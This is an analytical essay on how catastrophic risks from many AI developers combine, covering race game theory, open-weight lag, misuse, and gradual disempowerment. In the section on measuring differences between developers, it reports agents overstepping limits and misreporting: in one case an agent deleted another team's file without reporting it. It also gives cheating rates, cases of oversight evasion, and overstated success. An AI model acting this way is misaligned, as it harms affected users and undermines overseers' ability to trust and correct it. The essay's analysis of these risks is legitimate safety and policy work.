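Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would lower the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, everyone alive, or any number in between. That range covers almost four powers of ten, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if the number each could kill falls within a band 0.3 powers of ten wide, which is about 8 per cent of the range.

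The minimum rule can also hold without an attacker, if every developer faces the same unknown problem. Suppose that keeping control of a very capable AI requires a level of precaution that nobody knows, and that any developer below that level will fail. The world is safe only if the least careful developer meets it. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the careful developers have done too little and a 20 per cent chance that the reckless one has, the total risk is exactly 20 per cent. Perfect care by the four would not lower that risk, but bringing the fifth up to their standard would reduce it to 1 per cent. The Vienna students played a game with the same structure, under the minimum rule with an uncertain threshold, and most of their groups failed.

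Real risks probably lie between this case and full independence. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a single flaw in those methods could cause several developers' models to fail at once. Thefts, accidents and bad decisions are more likely to affect one developer at a time. Deliberate misuse comes closest to the minimum rule, because attackers can choose the weakest target.

### How many developers count

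An attacker needs a system that is both capable enough and badly protected, so the number of developers that matter depends on how capable a system must be to be dangerous. If only the best systems are dangerous, as few as three developers may matter: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If somewhat weaker systems are dangerous too, the number grows quickly, mainly because of open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it and alter it.

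Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three. The lag seems to be longer in hacking and other cyber skills, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

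Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. The second figure is probably the better guide, because public test questions can end up in a model's training data.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how close the race can be. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. Moonshot chose which results to publish, so they may overstate the model's abilities.

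The lag matters a great deal for misuse because, as Semafor notes, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its guardrails. The best open-weight model is therefore the weakest link for every ability it has, however well the closed models are protected. If a closed model becomes able to help design a pandemic virus, its safeguards may keep that ability from people who would misuse it for only four to ten months. That could still be long enough to prepare defences.

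Few people could run Kimi K3 at home, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. But Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card are only about a year or less behind the frontier.

Running a model of a given ability is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates that the cost falls about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even at the slowest rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $100 in two years.

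These figures are for using a model, not training one. They suggest that the number of people who can use a dangerous system will grow faster than the number of companies that can build one. A handful of companies may be all that matter for accidents during development, but the group relevant to misuse could eventually include anyone with a good computer. If each actor had an independent risk of 1 per cent, the combined risk would be 3 per cent for three actors, 9.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred.

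### How much they differ

Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, though nobody can measure a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

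The table shows results for seven of the 20 models in December 2026. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's account of the test.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
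| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8 to 63 per cent, so a generally careful company can still have a model that cheats often. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but the two worst were closed.

Safeguards against misuse differ less, at least among the newest leading models. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, a 3.3 per cent chance on GPT-6.2 Sol and a 6.2 per cent chance on Gemini 4 Neon.

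Cheating rates are only loose evidence about the risk of catastrophe. They can't serve as the probabilities in the formula for independent risks, since people run these models millions of times without disaster. A catastrophe would require a very capable system and an opportunity to do great harm, whereas deleting a colleague's file takes no special ability.

The ranking also depends on the test. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five earlier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, OpenAI's three tried to cheat in 11.4 to 14.1 per cent of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8 and 9.1 per cent. This reverses Gray Swan's order. AISI counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or broke an explicit rule, and used another AI model to look for such cases. Because that model may have missed some, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. It also cautions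 that cheating doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

Behaviour in everyday use may differ again. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2 per cent of them, and severe cases of overstating success about as often.

Still, cheating on low-stakes tasks may be a warning of worse behavior when the stakes are higher, a view Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. According to InternetUA, research by Anthropic in August 2026 gives this view some support, because models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

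Even a perfect measure of how often models cheat would not show how much harm each cheat could do. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. A very capable model that cheats in 1 per cent of runs could therefore be more dangerous than a weak one that cheats in 60 per cent.

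## When AI safety depends on the leader, the best defence or the total

A reckless developer undoes everyone else's care only if it can build a dangerous system and nobody can stop it or limit the damage. Otherwise, AI safety is not a weakest-link problem. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises a 2021 review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, separates AI problems that depend on one actor from those that depend on several, and suggests that no single type of solution is likely to address them all.

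### Only the leader's care counts

Suppose the first very capable AI system lets its owner prevent or defeat every later one. Other developers' precautions then make no difference, because their systems cannot do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes this assumption in an early model of an AI race.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The aggregation rule is therefore

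X = the safety level *s* of the team with the highest *c* − *s*

A reckless team matters only if it finishes first, but recklessness helps it do so. Suppose a capable team has *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8, while a weaker rival has *c* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.3. The rival wins by 0.4 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If the capable team lowered its safety level to 0.45, it would win by 0.45 to 0.4, and the risk would drop to 55 per cent. Taking less care can therefore make the world safer, which is impossible under the minimum rule. This gives every developer an excuse for cutting corners, but the excuse is valid only if a more reckless rival would otherwise have won.

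The losing teams still affect the risk through the pressure they put on the winner. Armstrong and colleagues describe this pressure with a number *e*, for enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins and sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70 per cent if *e* is 1 and 40 per cent if *e* is 0.5. When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ* ÷ (*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, also capped at 1. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

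All of this assumes that the first success ends the danger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists several things that could happen after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and one is that competitors soon catch up. The next table shows how this changes the earlier example, in which four careful developers each have a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe and a reckless one has a 20 per cent risk. If the leader does not cause a catastrophe, it has some chance of stopping all the others before they can.

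| Chance that a successful leader can stop the others | Total risk if a careful developer leads | Total risk if the reckless developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 3.2% | 20.3% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 21.6% |
| 0% | 23.2% | 23.2% |

Only the leader's precautions count in the top row. In the bottom row, who leads makes no difference, and the total is again close to the sum of the five risks.

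Today's leads are short, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. A short lead could still be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a rival three months behind would be only halfway there when the leader finished.

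Even a large lead might not be enough. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful and well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop out-of-control ones. Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust the good systems with the power they would need. He thinks only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly systems that people cannot correct. This seems to me the most serious objection, because the rule requires a leader that is able and willing to police the whole world, as well as ahead.

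### One method or defence protects everyone

AI safety is a best-shot good if one group can solve the problem for everybody. AI Impacts reasons that if governments were not racing each other, some would make a substantial attempt at the technical problems even without help, as they would with an asteroid. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. They suggest concentrating resources on a few such problems and making sure the solutions reach every country.

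Only one group needs to discover a safety method, but every developer has to use it. Suppose somebody finds a method that reduces any developer's risk of causing a catastrophe to 0.1 per cent. If all five developers in the example adopt it, the total risk falls from 23 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If only the reckless one declines, the total is still 20.3 per cent.

Whether a careless developer adopts a method depends largely on what the method does for its products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers people rate highly, is an encouraging case. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), it is now used by default in many language models. It costs only a moderate amount, works on top of other kinds of training and makes a raw model much more useful as well as less harmful, so even a company with no interest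 in safety would want it. A technique that made models slower or less capable would lack this appeal, and publishing every detail of it might not change what a careless developer does.

The inventor may also keep the method private. Blomquist and colleagues note that companies have less reason to pay for safety research if they expect to give away the results, and that states may hold back advances that they think give them a strategic advantage. Safety tests, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans are easy to share because they do little to make AI more powerful. Research on aligning or supervising very capable systems is harder to separate from research that improves them. Blomquist and colleagues propose using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the main principles while protecting sensitive details.

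*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses an international AI Safety Project that would give researchers exceptional computing power and access to models. A few governments and companies could start it, but the proposal calls for broad membership in the long run so that developers around the world recognise the research and use it.

A defensive system can protect people even if a careless developer doesn't cooperate. A vaccine, for example, works no matter who made the virus. But the defence has to arrive in time, and defenders may have only four to ten months before open-weight models gain a dangerous ability that the leading models already have. Engineers can often repair a software flaw within days, but Britain authorised its first Covid vaccine in December 2020, almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Defenders who waited for an engineered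 virus to appear would probably be too late, so they would need to build up general protection, such as stocks of good masks, before anyone could attack.

Defenders must also secure many vulnerabilities, while an attacker needs only one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem. If each target independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, an attacker who can try 100 targets has a 9.5 per cent chance of breaching at least one, and an attacker who can try 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. The harm from a successful attack depends on the target. A break-in at one hospital harms that hospital's patients, so the damage adds up across hospitals, whereas the escape of one lethal virus could harm everyone.

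The same analysis suggests that if AI decisively favoured defence, the world could rely less on pauses, which are hard to negotiate. That seems most plausible for software, where the same AI can look for flaws and repair them, and least plausible for biological attacks, because people have to manufacture and distribute the protection.

### Harm that adds up

The accounts so far all involve a single disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk, in which an abrupt event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

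Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI-made falsehoods have destroyed public trust, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together. A healthier society might have survived the same attack. The scenario therefore combines two rules, because one reckless actor could launch the attack but the damage depends on everything that went wrong beforehand.

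Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that needs no attack. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human labour. Payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Governments would collect more of their taxes from AI profits and might listen to citizens less, as some oil-rich states do now. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but AI systems that replaced them might not.

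Even if every developer built systems that do exactly what their owners ask, people could still lose their influence as one employer or ministry after another replaced them. The other rules all count the care of individual developers, which can't solve this problem by itself. Few researchers have studied whether individually safe systems are safe together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares work on AI safety with work on AI ethics, found only six papers connecting the two fields on this question. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. The total then includes the efforts of employers, voters and governments as well as those of frontier developers.

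Kasirzadeh expects the harms to aggravate one another, as do Kulveit and colleagues, so the total is unlikely to be a simple sum. Suppose five disruptions each do one unit of damage, and each of the ten possible pairs adds another half unit. The total is 10 units. Removing one disruption lowers it to 7, so removing a fifth of the disruptions prevents 30 per cent of the damage. As with climate change, partial efforts help, and no single party can cancel the efforts of the rest.

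Competition could weaken that last conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limit AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. Companies that keep humans in charge could likewise lose business to companies that don't. This resembles leakage in climate policy, and if the leakage were complete, every major economy would have to take part in limiting AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

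Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them and people organise and fight back, so a slide towards disempowerment could stall, reverse or set off a major conflict. This criticism is not entirely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics while AI-run security forces made protest less effective. They support this answer with incentives and historical analogies, but neither they nor Kasirzadeh can show that resistance would fail. The accumulative account explains how harm from many systems could combine much better than it explains how far the process would go.

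### Safety through mutual restraint

In 2016, AI Impacts imagined that governments rather than companies would lead the development of superintelligence, AI that vastly surpasses human abilities. It considered the technical problem easier to deal with than the danger that a government would keep the gains for its own country or political allies, either by building loyalty to them into the system's values or by controlling the system directly. Protection from this danger requires every capable government to hold back, so AI Impacts classed this protection as mutual restraint.

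The two problems are connected because a country that expects its rival to seize the gains has a reason to develop advanced AI first and neglect safety. Without restraint, even the technical work that one country would gladly have done alone may suffer.

This label leaves open how the parties' failures combine. One successful seizure of power could harm everyone, so the minimum rule applies there. Slowing development is closer to a sum, because one developer's restraint does some good, though Gan calculates that it achieves much less than a common rule for all developers.

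AI Impacts offers the taboo on using nuclear weapons as a precedent. No state has used them in war since 1945, although nuclear powers have fought countries without them and could have gained a military advantage by using them. A state that broke the taboo would lose its reputation and might start a nuclear war. AI Impacts suggests that a similar taboo could develop around superintelligence if all the countries capable of building it understood the danger, perhaps with the help of a treaty among them.

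The comparison has a serious weakness, because a loyalty hidden in an AI system might stay secret, while everybody would know if a state used a nuclear weapon. Other nuclear powers could also still retaliate after a nuclear attack, but a government that used superintelligence to take control might be beyond punishment. A taboo that relies on the threat of later punishment would fail in that case, so the parties would need to be able to inspect one another's systems before those systems became too powerful. More parties would also have to hold back than AI Impacts assumed, because private companies now build the leading models and could hide loyalties in them too.

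### Which rule fits which risk

The table gives the rule that seems to fit each risk best at present.

| Risk | Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over a very capable system | Close to a sum of the developers' risks | Several developers are near the frontier, and none can reliably stop the others |
| Misuse of released models | Weakest link, softened by defence | Attackers can choose the least protected model that is capable enough |
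| Gradual loss of human influence | Sum, with harms that aggravate one another | Many employers and governments each hand over a little |
| Seizure of the gains by one government or company | Mutual restraint, with one failure enough | A successful seizure might be irreversible |

The entry for loss of control is the least settled. It would move to the leader-only rule if one developer's lead widened and tests showed that its systems could find and disable other dangerous systems. It would move towards the best-shot rule if somebody proved that an alignment method worked and even careless companies adopted it because it improved their products. If accidents at different companies kept having the same cause, that would be evidence of a problem every developer has to solve, and the entry would move back towards the weakest-link rule.

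The most useful evidence on misuse would come from exercises that give attackers the best open-weight models and defenders the best closed ones. If the defenders regularly fixed weaknesses before the attackers could exploit them, safety would depend mainly on the best defence. The results could easily differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons, in which case the table would need a row for each.

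Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure the gradual loss of human influence, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision. Labour's share of American GDP has been stable for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be a warning. These measures can show whether the harm is growing, but deciding whether protection depends on the sum of countries' efforts or on the weakest link requires comparing countries. If those that limit AI keep their prosperity and their citizens' influence, their efforts count whatever others do. If business and power move to countries without limits, the problem is much closer to a weakest-link one.

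## Why a developer would proceed with a risk it shares

An AI catastrophe that harmed everyone would also harm the developer that caused it. Under the minimum rule, this should make developers careful, because a party that takes less care than the others also lowers its own protection. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, have each put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. Yet both are still building more powerful systems.

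A developer may proceed because it gains by going first, underestimates the danger, or lacks the skill to avoid it. It may also believe that a catastrophe would be just as likely if it stopped.

### A prize for taking less care

On Hirshleifer's island, an owner who builds a low dike saves only some labour and earth, but an AI developer that skips precautions may also overtake its rivals. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) combines the minimum rule with a prize for overtaking rivals.

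In this model, each developer chooses how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI more powerful, which helps the developer win, but everyone suffers a catastrophe if any developer exceeds a safe limit that nobody knows. So the risk depends only on the least cautious developer. Any other developer could give its AI just as much freedom without adding to the danger, and would then be more likely to win. All the developers end up equally reckless, at the level chosen by the one that values winning most.

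If *xᵢ* is the freedom that developer *i* allows, its chance of winning is

xᵢ^α ÷ (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + xₙ^α)

where α (alpha) measures how decisive a small advantage is. Suppose two developers are level and one gives its AI 1 per cent more freedom. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 50.7 per cent if α is 3, and to 57 per cent if α is 30.

Polborn works out an example in which the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to freedom. The table uses his formula to show the risk in the safest equilibrium when all developers consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good.

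| Developers | Risk if a small advantage matters little (α = 3) | Risk if it matters a lot (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A sole developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway. Hirshleifer's encouraging result about disasters therefore depends on no one gaining by shirking.

In Polborn's model, two rival developers are the worst case because taking slightly more risk is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. But Polborn assumes that all developers face the same unknown limit, so another developer adds no separate risk. If developers' risks were independent, each additional developer would add to the total risk.

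### Two parties and one winner

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models the race as a game between two parties that each either build superintelligence or hold back. The winner gains *W*, the loser loses *W*, and a catastrophe lowers each party's payoff by *D*. If neither builds, nothing changes. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. The winner then has probability *q* of losing control of its system and causing the catastrophe. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter.

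If the other party holds back, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, while holding back is worth zero. It is therefore better to hold back if

*q* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad, and 50 per cent if the two are equal in size. The next table shows what each outcome is worth to a party when *W* is 1 and *D* is 9.

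| Outcome for one party | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and the other holds back | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds back and the other builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by building, whether or not the other builds, although both would prefer that neither built. At 20 per cent, it is a stag hunt. The essay's title is therefore right only for parties that estimate the risk to be above their threshold, as its author acknowledges.

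Parties in a stag hunt still need to trust each other, and they need more trust when the risk is only just above the threshold. With these payoffs, a party should hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is more than (1 − *q*) ÷ 9*q*. This probability is 44 per cent if the risk is 20 per cent, but 90 per cent if the risk is 11 per cent.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find the same two possibilities for countries choosing whether to speed up AGI development. In their model, if either country speeds up, both bear a shared cost. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. Before the shared cost, its expected gain is a quarter of the 80-point difference, or 20. The countries face a prisoner's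 dilemma if the shared cost is below 20 and a stag hunt if it is above. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and also finds that adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

In both the essay's game and Abraham and colleagues' game, a party whose rival goes ahead should go ahead too, however high the risk, unless disaster is certain. This follows from an assumption in both games that a second reckless party adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among their model's limitations.

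### If either system can cause a catastrophe

The essay's author notes in a comment that restraint may become the only equilibrium if the loser's system is also dangerous, but gives no figures. The following calculation extends the essay's game and does not come from the essay.

Suppose both parties finish their systems, and each system has an independent chance *q* of causing a catastrophe. The payoffs are still 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for a catastrophe. If one party is already building, the other can hold back or build its own system.

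1. If it holds back, it gets −9 with probability *q* and −1 otherwise, which is worth −9*q* − (1 − *q*).
2. If it joins in, the chance of a catastrophe rises from *q* to *q* + *q*(1 − *q*), because the second system may fail even if the first does not. If neither fails, the party is as likely to win as to lose, which is worth zero on average. Joining in is therefore worth −9*q* − 9*q*(1 − *q*).
3. Holding back is better if 9*q*(1 − *q*) is greater than 1 − *q*. Dividing both sides by 1 − *q* gives 9*q* > 1, or *q* > 1/9.

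If the other party holds back, the threshold is still 10 per cent, since only one system exists. Above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, restraint is therefore best whatever the other party does, and each party would hold back without needing to trust the other. At a risk of 20 per cent, for example, holding back while a rival builds is still worth −2.60, but building too is now worth −3.24. The game is a stag hunt only between 10 and 11 per cent, and a prisoner's dilemma below 10 per cent.

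Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when every system is dangerous than when only the winner's is. How much easier depends on how often a winner that keeps control of its own system can stop the loser's. If it can do so half the time, the risk above which a developer does better to hold back while its rival builds doubles to 22 per cent. If it can do so more than eight times in nine, building is better at any risk short of certainty.

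The thresholds also depend on what each party wants. One reader of the essay suggests that a leader may expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. Such a leader might value winning at far more than a ninth of the harm from a catastrophe, and so accept a much higher risk.

### When others are already racing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between safety and speed, which makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had left the market, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

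The two-party game has the same feature if only the winner's system matters. At a risk of 20 per cent, even finishing first has an expected payoff of −1.00, but a party whose rival is building raises its expected payoff from −2.60 to −1.80 by building too.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous, because each firm spends a larger share on speed and the whole industry moves faster. An earlier model by Polborn, who also worked on this one, gives the opposite result. In that model, developers choose only how much freedom to give their AI, and newcomers reduce the benefit of being slightly more reckless. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether a market with fewer AI companies would be safer.

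The model could also explain why AI companies ask governments to regulate them. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may want common rules because they would let it spend more on safety without falling behind.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to the decision to race. Suppose AGI is worth *V* to the first party to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs *I*, and with probability *q* it causes a catastrophe in which each party loses *D*. The first party's expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* − *I*, and the other's is −*qD*. Both payoffs include −*qD*, so it cancels when a party compares going first with going second. Going first is better than going second if *V* exceeds *I* ÷ (1 − *q*), but it has positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + *qD*) ÷ (1 − *q*). Tan calls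 the range between these two values the "suicide region".

| Cost of a catastrophe to each party | Going first beats going second if *V* exceeds | Going first has positive expected value if *V* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 2,000 | 12.5 | 512.5 |

The table assumes a risk of 20 per cent and a deployment cost of 10. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe widens the suicide region without making either party more cautious. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

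The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the rival deploying immediately if the first party doesn't. Suppose *V* is 100 and a catastrophe costs 1,000. Going first is worth −130, going second is worth −200, and both parties get zero if neither deploys. So waiting is better if the rival is less than 65 per cent likely to deploy, and this matters more the larger the catastrophe is. Waiting may also be better even if the rival is certain to deploy eventually, because Tan assumes that safety improves with research time. If a delay reduced the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, going second would be worth −50, compared with −130 for going first now.

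Tan's result therefore applies to the last moments of a race, when a rival is about to deploy a system that no delay would make safer. He describes his model as one of a race already under way, in contrast to that of Abraham and colleagues. But a developer could easily convince itself that the race had reached its last moments when it hadn't. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a party that races because it thinks its rival's haste is inevitable may be contributing to that haste.

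### Misjudging the risk

Each developer may also believe that it would be safer than its rivals. For example, a developer might put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent if it goes first and 30 per cent if its rival does. If a catastrophe would do it 1,000 units of harm, going first lowers its expected harm from 300 to 200. Tan calls this extra benefit of 100 the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the harm, so the developers most worried about catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in Amodei's case for keeping Anthropic at the frontier, where it can influence the industry's safety standards, and in Musk's decision to found xAI.

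The argument may be sound for a developer that really is safer, but two rivals can't each be safer than the other. If each believes it is the safer one, both will rush. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster could even speed up the race, because each developer would become more afraid of what its rivals might do.

Fear of a rival has misled people before. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion and at first vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

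Developers can misjudge their own technology too. Polborn describes how Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, refused to go ahead if the chance of a bomb destroying the Earth exceeded about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn thinks such precision was unrealistic, because the real danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times as much energy as its designers had calculated, because they wrongly thought one ingredient, lithium-7, was almost inert.

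Underestimating the risk can make a bad gamble look good. In the two-party game, a developer that believes its risk is 5 per cent when it is actually 20 per cent expects to gain 0.50 by building alone, but its true expected payoff is −1.00. It would suffer from a catastrophe too, but this doesn't deter it because it thinks one is unlikely.

A developer may also proceed because it lacks skill. It may take every precaution it knows of and still build a dangerous system, and if it doesn't know how to make the system safe, it may also fail to notice the danger. Such a developer is not free-riding and would probably welcome advice, unlike one that understands the danger but proceeds because it wants the prize.

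### The unilateralist's curse

The more developers there are, the more likely at least one is to make a serious mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several actors can do something that affects everybody, and each decides for itself whether doing so would be good. If ten actors each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful project to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With three actors it is about 14 per cent, and with a hundred it is over 99 per cent.

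None of the actors has to be selfish or biased. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, they all want what is best for everyone, and they overestimate a project's value as often as they underestimate it. Their average estimate may be accurate, but the most optimistic actor decides whether the project goes ahead. Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly thought that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it made no difference that they hadn't.

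AI developers probably make some of the same errors of judgement, because they read much of the same research. If all ten made the same judgement, the chance that any of them would wrongly proceed would be only 5 per cent, but if one did, all ten would.

An actor that understands the curse can allow for it by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a project is as likely to be good as bad, and the actors' errors are typically about as large as the differences between projects. A single actor should proceed if its estimate of the project's value is above zero, but if there are four actors, each should proceed only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to their paper, argues that people often wrongly assume the curse affects all agents, however they reason.

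This correction is harder to make in a race. A developer that sees others hold back can't easily tell whether they think the project is dangerous or just haven't managed to build it yet. The developer also has a financial reason to prefer the second explanation.

Another reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether discouraging lone action would have made history better. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone actions that succeeded better than those that failed, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical record is also a poor guide to gambles that could kill everyone, because it can only include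 gambles that people survived.

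## How many parties a treaty needs

Suppose ten equal parties join a treaty one at a time, and those still outside do nothing. If efforts add up, each new member brings a tenth of the full benefit. Under the minimum rule, the first nine bring no benefit and the tenth brings all of it.

Independent risks fall between the two. Suppose each party has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe outside the treaty and a 1 per cent chance inside it. With *k* members, the chance that nobody causes one is

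0.99^k × 0.90^(10 − k)

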